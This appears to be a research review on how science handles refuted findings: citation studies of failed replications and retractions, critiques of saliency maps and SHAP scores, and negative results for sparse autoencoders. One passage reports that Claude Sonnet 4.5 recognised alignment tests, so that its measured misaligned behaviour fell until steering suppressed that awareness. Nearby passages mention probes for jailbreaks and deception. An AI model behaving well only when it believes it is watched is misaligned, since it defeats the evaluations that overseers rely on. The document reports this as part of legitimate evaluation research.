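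In economics, two studies found no fall in citations. Coupé and Reed (2021), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, started with 204 replicated papers, 111 of which had failed to replicate, and matched as many as they could to unreplicated papers with almost the same citation history. The failed papers were cited no less than their matches. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, examined 56 comments in the *American Economic Review*, which are short articles that challenge an earlier paper in the same journal. They plotted each original paper's yearly citations and saw no drop after the comment appeared, even when it had identified serious problems.

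These results may conflict less than they seem to. Citation counts vary so much between papers that a study of 98 could easily miss a real fall of 14%. Clark and colleagues calculate that even their method needs about 100 failed papers to have a good chance of detecting an immediate drop, and von Hippel's sample contained only about 60.

Follow-up time also matters. Some papers in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample had only one year of citation data after the replication, and a new paper often takes longer than that to write and publish. If the citation shortfall grows with time, as Clark and colleagues found, a study that stops early will miss most of it. But short follow-up can't explain the results in economics, since Coupé and Reed followed every paper for at least three years and got the same result when they required five.

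The choice of comparison group is harder to resolve. Clark and colleagues did not compare the failed papers with successful ones. Psychologists became more suspicious of small, surprising experiments in general after about 2012, and in this design that suspicion would look like an effect of the failed replications. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's figures give some reason to worry. In their model, yearly citations were about nine lower than expected after the replications appeared, for successes and failures alike. (They assumed that citations change along a straight line as a paper ages, whereas Clark and colleagues fitted a curve, so the common drop may come partly from the model.)

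Matching on citation history avoids this problem but tends to exclude heavily cited papers, which have few close matches. In Coupé and Reed's strictest comparison, the typical replicated paper had only six citations when its replication appeared, so there were few citations to lose. Ankel-Peters and colleagues studied far more prominent papers, but they judged the trends by eye, and a 14% drop would be hard to see in citation counts that rise and fall every year. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) describes a study that may do better, because it uses matched controls and draws on a library of more than 1,000 replications from many fields. Even if the 14% estimate is right, the refuted papers kept about 86% of their expected citations.

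### Retracted papers

Retraction has a much larger effect. Coupé and Reed describe two studies that matched retracted biomedical papers with similar ones and estimated that retraction cut yearly citations by 65% and 69%. One of the studies also found a drop of 5% to 10% for papers on related topics. According to Matt Clancy's newsletter article *Does Science Self-Correct?*, the drop for related papers is largest when the retraction casts doubt on the findings, and smaller when it was for a problem such as missing permission to use the data.

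Authors who cite a retracted paper seldom mention the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical authors cited a paper after its retraction, and found that 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Some of the other authors had presumably finished writing before the notice came out, but a publication delay of a few months cannot explain citations many years later.

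Retraction therefore seems to work mainly by getting people to stop citing a paper altogether. One likely reason is that the journal attaches the notice to the paper, where a reader may see it. Another is that many retractions involve fraud or errors so basic that nobody wants to defend the work. The citation counts cannot separate these explanations. Since most negative results about AI methods give a journal no grounds for retraction, the figures for failed replications are probably the better guide to what happens after such results.

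### How a refuted claim keeps its citations

An author may need a reference for a claim in an introduction, for example that self-control runs out with use. The author is not testing the claim and may not care much about it. A third of the citing papers that Hardwicke and colleagues read were reviews, commentaries and other papers without data. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists cite only a small fraction of the relevant work and choose references mainly for their power to persuade readers. A famous paper with a large effect is ideal for persuading them, and mentioning a replication that found no effect only complicates the sentence.

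An author may copy a reference from someone else's paper. *Read Before You Cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) tracked this copying through misprints. Of about 4,300 citations to one well-known paper, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. People rarely make the same typing error independently, so most of those 78 citations must have been copied. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of citing authors had read the original. That estimate may be too low, since an author can read a paper and still copy the reference from elsewhere. Still, copying can keep a refuted paper in use, because a reference list copied from a paper written before the refutation will not include the refutation.

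Selective citation can also build authority for a claim that never had good evidence. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped 242 papers about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis and the 675 citations among them. He traced the claim that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, damages patients' muscles. Authors cited the supporting studies heavily and ignored several that contradicted them. Papers with no data of their own then repeated the claim, which gave later authors more sources to cite but no new evidence. Some authors cited a hypothesis as established fact. Few of them had to be dishonest for this to happen, because anyone who relies on one-sided references will tend to produce another one-sided list.

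Even an author who looks for contrary evidence may not find it, because the original paper usually doesn't link to it. The Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?* explains that keyword searches work badly because researchers also use "replication" and "reproduction" for other things. The Open Science Collaboration put 100 replications into one article, where each original study was only a small part. That probably helps explain why von Hippel found so few citations of the replications, while Hardwicke and colleagues, who studied highly publicised replications of particular findings, found more. Wikipedia's editors may also miss replications or leave them out. *Wikipedia citations to FReD replication pairs* (2026) found 422 replicated studies among the references of English Wikipedia, but articles cited a replication alongside the original for only 54 of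 them.

Better links would not fix everything. The comments in the *American Economic Review* appear in the same journal as the papers they criticise and have the word "comment" in their titles, yet they average seven citations a year, compared with 74 for the originals. Ankel-Peters and colleagues also found that, of 205 references to an original in the *Review* and its two sister journals, 41 cited the comment alongside it.

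### Silence and open disagreement

An author who cites a refuted paper with approval may not know of the refutation, may have chosen to leave it out, or may have good reasons to reject it. Disagreement is visible only when an author cites both the paper and its refutation. Hardwicke and colleagues found 127 cases where an author cited both, and in 60 of them the author still cited the original favourably. In 31 of those 60, the author gave at least one argument for doing so. Across all 127 cases, authors made 58 arguments. They appealed to differences in method or circumstances in 45, pointed to other supporting evidence in 11, and questioned the replicators' expertise in two.

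Much of this looks like healthy scientific argument. More than half of the papers that defended an original finding included newly collected data. Few of the defenders seem to have had a personal stake. Of the 45 papers, three shared an author with an original study, and nine had at least one author who had previously collaborated with an original study's first author. Hardwicke and colleagues got these figures by matching surnames, so they may have missed some connections. But most authors who cited the famous ego depletion paper did not mention the replication.

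Ignorance cannot explain every citation that omits a refutation. The psychologists who ran the original studies knew, or could easily have known, how their work had fared in the 2015 project. *Revised: Are studies that replicate cited more?*, an online analysis from 2019, found no significant difference in self-citation between studies that had replicated and studies that had not. Some psychologists whose studies failed presumably thought the replication was wrong. In economics, Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed both critics and original authors and found that they often disagreed about whether a paper's main contribution had survived. Someone who cites only the original paper may have read the whole exchange and sided with the original authors.

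There is also some evidence that telling researchers about replication results helps. Hardwicke and colleagues cite an experiment in which research psychologists revised their beliefs after seeing such results, though only modestly. They caution that people may respond differently when their own work is at stake or others are watching.

Papers that favour a refuted claim may dispute the refutation at first and later stop mentioning it. In 2006, two years after the oestrogen trial, 15 of the 29 favourable papers in Tatsioni and colleagues' sample cited it, and defenders were arguing about the women's ages, the type of hormone and the dose. A decade after the beta-carotene trials, none of the 10 favourable papers cited the best-known one, and only one offered any counterargument. The numbers are small and the two claims differ in other ways. If the pattern is general, the argument eventually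 stops, and later authors cite the claim without knowing it was ever disputed.

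## Heat maps and feature scores after the randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues published their randomisation tests of saliency maps in 2018. Other researchers argued over the tests for years and found real faults in them, although none of the critics defended a method that ignores the model. Meanwhile, researchers in medicine and genetics have published thousands of papers that use saliency maps or similar methods, and many of these papers do little to check the results.

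### How a gradient becomes a heat map

An image classifier computes a score for each class it knows, such as "espresso" or "baboon". Call the score for one class S and the image x. The simplest saliency map gives, for every pixel, the rate at which S would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

For the toy model whose output is three times its first input minus its second, this gradient is (3, −1) everywhere. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, and it describes only how the output responds to very small changes to each image.

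Backpropagation computes the gradient one layer at a time, from the class score back to the pixels, multiplying by each layer's weights. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A unit that outputs zero blocks the gradient, because a tiny change to its input doesn't change its output. The resulting maps are often grainy and hard to read.

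Guided Backpropagation backpropagates as usual, except that it sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. Suppose a pixel feeds two active ReLU units, h₁ and h₂, which both equal the pixel's value, and the class score is S = 2h₁ − 5h₂. The true gradient is 2 − 5 = −3, so brightening the pixel lowers the score. Guided Backpropagation discards the −5 and gives +2. Its maps look much cleaner, but they are no longer gradients of the class score.

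Grad-CAM goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer. There the network holds a stack of coarse grids, A¹, A² and so on, each of which marks where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives grid k a weight, which is the average gradient over its Z cells, and then adds up the weighted grids and removes anything negative:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM produces a blurry heat map that highlights part of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that heat map by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

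### Two ways to remove what a network has learned

For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs. They made a map for a photograph, replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, and made the map again. They then worked down through the network in 17 stages until they had replaced all the learned weights. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They also tested small networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

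At each stage, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the new map with the original. Its measures included the rank correlation between pixels and SSIM, which scores how similar two images are in structure. To calibrate the measures, it compared gradient maps with pure noise and got scores very close to zero.

In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training set, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and then trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. If a map reflects what a network has learned about images and their labels, this network's maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

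The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In one example, a network was trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the child's bones. The Guided Backpropagation maps from the trained network and from one with random weights were "virtually indistinguishable".

Integrated Gradients is harder to classify. It multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and a reference input, which is usually all black, so the image remains visible in the resulting map. Adebayo and colleagues point out that for a linear model with random weights, the map is a noisy version of the input image. A viewer may therefore see a bird in the map only because the photograph contains one.

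They also worked out why an untrained network can outline objects. Their example is a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units nearby. In a flat region, neighbouring units are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the value changes. This happens with almost any weights, including random ones.

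In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues corrected a bug in their Guided Backpropagation experiments. The original paper had said that randomising the weights made no difference to these maps. The corrected results show that the method is insensitive to the weights in the higher layers, but that randomising the lower layers distorts the map. Adebayo and colleagues say that their findings stand, because the map from a fully randomised network still looks very like the input image. That seems fair as a practical conclusion, but the correction removed the most striking version of the claim, that the maps are as independent of the network's weights as the output of an edge detector.

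### Objections to the tests

Heat maps for a trained and an untrained network can match even if the method describes both networks faithfully. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to see, so both networks respond mainly to it and a correct map for either one highlights it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding by the task, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the comparison. ImageNet photographs, which often show one object in the centre, may have the same problem.

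Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained and an untrained network should rely on different parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided Backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks when given an intact digit. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. The maps for an untrained network covered both photographs, while those for the trained network covered only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on these tasks.

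These experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But they are small, and Yona and Greenfeld present example maps for readers to judge by eye, a practice the randomisation tests were supposed to replace. The objection also does little to help someone working with ordinary photographs. If a trained and an untrained network produce the same map for a photograph of a bird, the map may well be correct, but it is not evidence that the network has learned anything about birds.

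Another objection is that noisy methods pass too easily. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that unrelated noise gets close to the best possible score when SSIM is the measure, so a useless method that returned new random noise every time would do very well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise, which gives the plain gradient an unearned advantage.

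Binder and colleagues compared the methods with a different test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They blurred the regions that each method had scored highest, one after another, and measured how far the network's score for the class fell. If a method has found the regions that matter, the score should fall quickly. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, reversing the order from the randomisation test. They acknowledge that this test has a weakness too, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike any image the network was trained on.

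Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the top of a network changes less than it seems to. If the units for one part of an image are ten times as active as those for another part of the same size, and random weights replace the next layer, then by their formula the weaker part has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger part. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activity past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may hardly affect the output. In both cases a faithful map should keep some of its structure, and a method that produces a completely different map may be worse than one that doesn't. They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but that nobody should use it to rank methods that do respond.

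The original scoring also caused problems, because Adebayo and colleagues often compared maps after removing the plus and minus signs. Binder and colleagues cite a reply from Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes the weight randomisation test if the maps keep their signs.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test. One version reduces the noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. The other doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures the entropy of each map, ξ, which is high when the map's values are spread evenly over their range, and calculates the relative rise after randomising the whole network:

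(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

A positive result means that the map became more disordered, as it should when the network has nothing left to explain.

Averaging worsened the scores of gradient-based methods and barely changed those of Guided Backpropagation, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Unless the averaging left a lot of noise behind, noise explains only a small part of the gap. On the entropy version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient.

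The repaired tests are not reliable enough to settle the ranking either. Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of the original test and its two repaired versions on a scale from 0 to 1. In each of 16 comparisons, one of the repaired versions beat the original, often by less than the margin of error, but no test scored above 0.74. In some settings, a map of random numbers ranked slightly above Grad-CAM.

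### What survives of the result

The ranking does not survive. The 2018 tests no longer give anyone a good reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation.

Yona and Greenfeld, Binder and colleagues, and Hedström and colleagues all accept that an explanation has to depend on the model it explains. When Hedström and colleagues randomised the network, the explanations from every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed at least somewhat. Every method therefore passed the test as a yes-or-no check, though all scored poorly in absolute terms.

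The finding that Guided Backpropagation responds only weakly to the higher layers also holds, at least on ordinary images. Those layers turn general visual patterns into scores for particular classes, so the weak response matters more to someone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another than to someone who wants to see which parts of a picture the network responds to in general.

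Researchers now use random networks as a comparison for much more than heat maps. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because they had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for AI, in which attribution methods, linear probes and sparse autoencoders all produced plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes that researchers routinely test an interpretability finding against a randomised version of the same network, and calls this a low bar. A method can pass this test and still give wrong answers about a trained network.

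### Why a method that passes can still mislead

A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows how this can happen to methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The problem appears even in a model with a single input.

Suppose the reference input is 0 and the actual input is 1. Model A's output always equals its input. Model B's output rises steadily from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to one half, then falls steadily to 1 as the input goes from one half to 1. Completeness requires the input's score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, so the score is 1 for both models, even though a slight increase in the input would raise A's output and lower B's. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs.

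The plain gradient is 1 for A and −2 for B, so it does distinguish the models. This is why Bilodeau and colleagues find that methods with attractive mathematical guarantees are often less reliable than the gradient for questions about small changes. The gradient can still mislead about larger changes. The theorem also covers the reverse case, in which two models receive different scores but behave identically near the input.

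Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. If a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would help, the lender can raise the score in the data and see what the model does. To find out whether a classifier relies on a watermark in an X-ray, a researcher can alter the watermark. This takes more model runs than a heat map, and someone has to decide what they want to know. It is also an obvious baseline for any attribution method meant to answer the same question.

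The theorem requires a rich class of models, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions. A single group of correlated features is enough to make individual feature scores fail. The paper proposes scoring groups of features as a remedy.

### A SHAP score for an irrelevant input

SHAP has another problem, which a four-line table can show. Its scores estimate Shapley values, which economists devised to divide a team's winnings among the players. In SHAP, the model's inputs are the players.

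An input's Shapley value measures how much the average output changes when that input is fixed at its actual value. The change depends on which other inputs are already fixed and which still vary, so the Shapley value is the average change over every order in which the inputs could be fixed.

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) only if an applicant has both a steady income and a clean credit record, and otherwise outputs 0. An applicant with a clean record but no steady income gets a refusal. The record is irrelevant to this refusal, because the model would refuse anyone without an income. If all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, the averages are:

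| Inputs fixed at the applicant's values | Average output |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 1/4 |
| Credit record only | 1/2 |
| Income only | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

Fixing the record first raises the average output by 1/4, from 1/4 to 1/2. Fixing it after the income has no effect. The irrelevant record's score is the average of these two changes, 1/8. Income's score is −3/8, and the two scores add up to −1/4, which is the gap between this refusal and the average output.

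Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object to scores of this kind. They count an input as relevant if it belongs to a set of inputs that guarantees the prediction, but would not if any input were dropped. In the loan example, income alone guarantees the refusal, so the record is irrelevant. Income still gets the larger score there, but Marques-Silva and Huang show that an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which a relevant input scores exactly zero and an irrelevant one does not. These results concern exact Shapley values, so a better approximation would not fix the problem.

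The 1/8 is correct arithmetic. Someone who knew nothing about the applicant, and then learned that the credit record was clean, should raise their estimate of the chance of approval from 1/4 to 1/2. The score averages changes like this one. It is reasonable to want to know that average, but many users misread it as a measure of what mattered to this decision.

The usual description of SHAP encourages that reading. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes an earlier paper that says an input with no influence on the prediction receives a score of zero. The guarantee covers only inputs that never change the model's average output, whichever other inputs are held fixed. A credit record affects predictions for applicants who have an income, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it, even for an applicant whose record made no difference.

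Marques-Silva and Huang work with small yes-or-no functions and treat all inputs as equally likely. Their examples prove that misleading scores exist but give little evidence of how often SHAP misleads people who use it on real data.

### How often researchers check their explanations

This would matter less if researchers tested explanations before relying on them. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024 that applied AI to cancer scans. In 305 of them (82.2%), the researchers used only after-the-fact explanations, which they produced by applying an explanation method to a model that was already trained. Most of these explanations were visualisations or scores for individual features.

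Just 193 of the 371 studies validated their explanations in any way.

| How the study validated its explanations | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Judgement of experts or users | 104 |
| A mixture of approaches | 74 |
| Quantitative metrics alone | 10 |
| Clinical knowledge | 8 |

(The categories add up to slightly more than 193.) Some of the 74 mixed studies may have included metrics, so at least 10 studies used quantitative checks. The review also left out studies that mentioned explainability only superficially, which probably makes the field look more careful than it is.

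Expert judgement is useful for finding out whether a heat map helps a radiologist, but it is weak evidence that the map describes the model. A radiologist is likely to approve of a map that highlights a tumour, even if the method mostly traces edges, because tumours often have visible edges. Adebayo and colleagues warned that people who already know where the answer should be are prone to confirmation bias when they look at these maps. The risk to patients is limited for now, since only 45 of the studies reported building their model into a system that supports clinical decisions.

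Genomics has a similar problem on a larger scale. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, searched for papers on interpretable machine learning in genetics and related fields and found 3,575 from 2010 to 2025. In 86% of them, the researchers used a single interpretability method without comparing it with another or justifying the choice. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the result. Only about 100 papers (2.81%) tested an interpretation with a laboratory experiment. In most papers, the researchers presented one to three successful examples, usually without saying how many others they had looked at.

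A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted these data from the full papers, guided by ten examples that Zhou and colleagues had prepared by hand. One of the researchers then checked its output for 100 randomly chosen papers and agreed with 98% of it. The true error rate could be higher, because people may be more inclined to agree with an answer in front of them than to reach it independently, but it would have to be far higher to change the overall findings. A larger worry is that broad search terms such as "attention mechanism" may have brought in papers whose researchers were not seriously trying to explain a model.

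Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the choice of attribution method matters. They trained three kinds of model to predict where five proteins bind to DNA, then applied five attribution methods to the same predictions. If the methods all describe the model correctly, they should broadly agree. The average rank correlation between any two methods was at most 0.373, and for one pair it was slightly below zero.

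The methods disagree less about the positions that matter most. Zhou and colleagues compared each method's 20 highest-scoring positions and divided the number that two methods shared by the number that appeared on either list. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agreed most, with a score of 0.494. Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but two lists of 20 with that score share about 13 entries. The audit also used absolute scores, and discarding the signs had already distorted results in the randomisation tests. Even so, most pairs agreed less than this, and a researcher who uses only one method would not see the disagreement.

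The methods also varied in how well they located known binding sites. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding site, all five did reasonably well. For SP1 and TBP, whose sites tend to lie in stretches of DNA with an unusual chemical make-up, nearly all the highlighted regions missed the site. Some of these misses may not be errors in the maps, because a model could have learned to recognise the general make-up of the surrounding DNA, and an accurate map of that model would not highlight the binding site. But masking the highest-scoring positions hardly changed the predictions for these two proteins, so the maps had not identified a small set of positions on which the model depended.

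Feature scores can also be unstable. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) repeatedly split tabular datasets into training and test sets and compared the resulting explanations. Popular methods often ranked the features differently from one split to the next, and the explanations were less stable than the predictions. More accurate models did not have more stable explanations.

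The figures from cancer imaging and genomics show that researchers use these methods without validating them, which is different from using refuted methods. Grad-CAM passed the original randomisation tests, so researchers who present Grad-CAM maps without checking them are careless, but they are not ignoring the 2018 result. The objections to SHAP concern what people infer from its scores, and a researcher who knows exactly what a Shapley value measures may use it properly.

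It is much harder to find out how many researchers still use the methods that failed. Gan and colleagues include Guided Backpropagation among the popular methods they tested, and discuss research that used random weights and shuffled labels to check saliency maps. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, published in January 2026, lists Guided Grad-CAM among methods that have become more common in computer vision and medical imaging. Both papers show that researchers still know these methods and consider them worth mentioning, but neither counts users, and researchers can test a method without relying on it. Without yearly counts for each method, like those for hormone prescriptions, nobody can say whether the 2018 result led researchers to use Guided Backpropagation less.

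## Sparse autoencoders after the negative results of 2025

Some of the heaviest users of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were research teams at AI companies that published both their negative results and what they decided to do next. These decisions are therefore better documented than those about heat maps, because researchers who publish heat maps rarely explain what would make them give up the method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its SAE research in March 2025, while Anthropic's team was still testing new kinds of SAE in June 2026. Neither team now has a complete catalogue of a model's concepts as its main goal.

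### From a model's activity to a list of features

In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each layer's activity is a list of 2,304 numbers. Researchers had tried to interpret a network's individual units, or neurons, but found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different direction for each concept. A direction is a pattern spread over many neurons, and these patterns overlap.

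Researchers train an SAE to undo the overlap. It takes the activity x and works in two steps:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each entry of z measures how strongly one feature is active, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry in z, plus a constant. The list z is much longer than x but mostly zeros. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active at a time in their main comparisons.

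Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some newer designs control the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps only the k largest feature values for each word.

Suppose a network has two neurons but three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activity (−1, 1.74) is twice the second direction, so z = (0, 2, 0) reconstructs it perfectly. So does z = (1, 3, 1), because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. The penalty is 2λ for the first answer and 5λ for the second, so the first has the lower loss. It is also the correct answer, because only one concept is active.

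In this example the three directions were known in advance, but a real SAE has to learn its directions, and the loss has no term for concepts. Researchers hoped that the dictionary with the best balance of accuracy and sparsity would be the one the model itself uses. Early results encouraged them. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic found features in a small language model for things like DNA sequences and legal language, and other researchers later trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4. If SAEs had worked as hoped, researchers could have read a description of any activity in any model, which would have made most other interpretability work easier.

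### Detecting a known concept

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAE features came close to the model's real concepts, they should help with a practical, measurable task. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into complying). The important test was on unfamiliar data, because a linear probe can use every number in the model's activity and so might learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so.

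They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with other jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The score was the chance that a probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature could not properly separate even the training examples. Probes with about 20 features could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The SAEs had been trained on general text, so the team also tuned them on chat conversations, but this closed only about half the gap.

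Part of the problem was that the reconstruction x̂ lost information. When the team trained linear probes on x̂ instead of the original activity x, the score fell by about 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar data (0.039 with tuned SAEs).

The result refutes the prediction that a probe built from a few SAE features would be more robust, at least for this concept and these SAEs. It is weaker evidence about whether the features match the model's own concepts, because the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. An SAE could then work correctly and still be of little use here. Smith and colleagues say they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. The team had learned from an SAE feature for question marks that only the harmless training prompts contained questions,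 and removing such giveaways before the final tests helped the linear probe too.

A result on one task would not settle much, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes under four difficult conditions: little data, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. They also tested whether SAE probes add anything to a toolkit that already contains the alternatives, which is a fairer question than which method wins. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but the researchers could not design a combination of SAE and ordinary probes that consistently beat a combination of ordinary probes alone.

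This supports the DeepMind result but is not fully independent of it, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies. Smith and colleagues also cite an Apollo Research finding that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. But a team at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse. That advantage came from taking each feature's highest value in the prompt, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed that more flexible ordinary probes can usually match it.

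### Steering a model

Users also hoped to steer models with features. A researcher steers a model by adding a direction to its internal activations, or subtracting one, to make a concept more or less prominent in the output. Wu and colleagues compared steering methods in a 2025 benchmark called AxBench, and the paper's subtitle reports that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

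When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team took a pair of prompts, one typical of a test and one typical of real use, and calculated the difference between the activations they produced. Subtracting that difference from the model's activations partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that SAEs did no better, despite the effort researchers had put into them. This simple method can be hard to beat because someone who can write two prompts that differ in the right way already has a direction, and does not need to search an SAE's dictionary for one.

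A feature with an accurate label can still be a poor means of controlling a model's output. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features from a method closely related to the SAE, both active on the word "green" when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other left the answer unchanged because that feature affected only the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours.

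The Anthropic researchers then collected ten groups of three to five such look-alikes and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the output. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. With the usual descriptions (the texts that activate a feature most and the words it promotes), the model scored 0.446. It improved to 0.355 when it could also see which later features each candidate influenced. The usual descriptions were bound to do badly because the researchers chose features that looked alike. But anyone who finds a plausible feature in a dictionary still has to test whether it changes the output.

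### Random features that score well

The probing and steering results concern how useful SAEs are. Korznikov and colleagues tested more directly whether SAEs find the right features, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and mixed about 20 of them into each sample. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

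When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the data but found almost none of the true directions. One of them, BatchTopK, found three out of 3,200. The fourth, the TopK SAE, found 99.9%, so the data can't explain why the others failed. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to happen in real models, TopK found 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features.

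The true features of real language models are unknown, so for these models the researchers used their weakened, partly random SAEs. They fixed either the features' directions or their activation patterns, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Variation reproduced | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Editing |
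| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The close scores that Korznikov and colleagues highlight come from the best weakened version for each test, so "nearly match" fairly describes those best cases but not the full set of results. No single weakened version matched the trained SAE on every test. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

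The version that did best overall is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so up to 36% of each direction's squared length could be learned. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces that share to about 10%. The editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so most of each score does not depend on the looser limit. The version with random activation patterns did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

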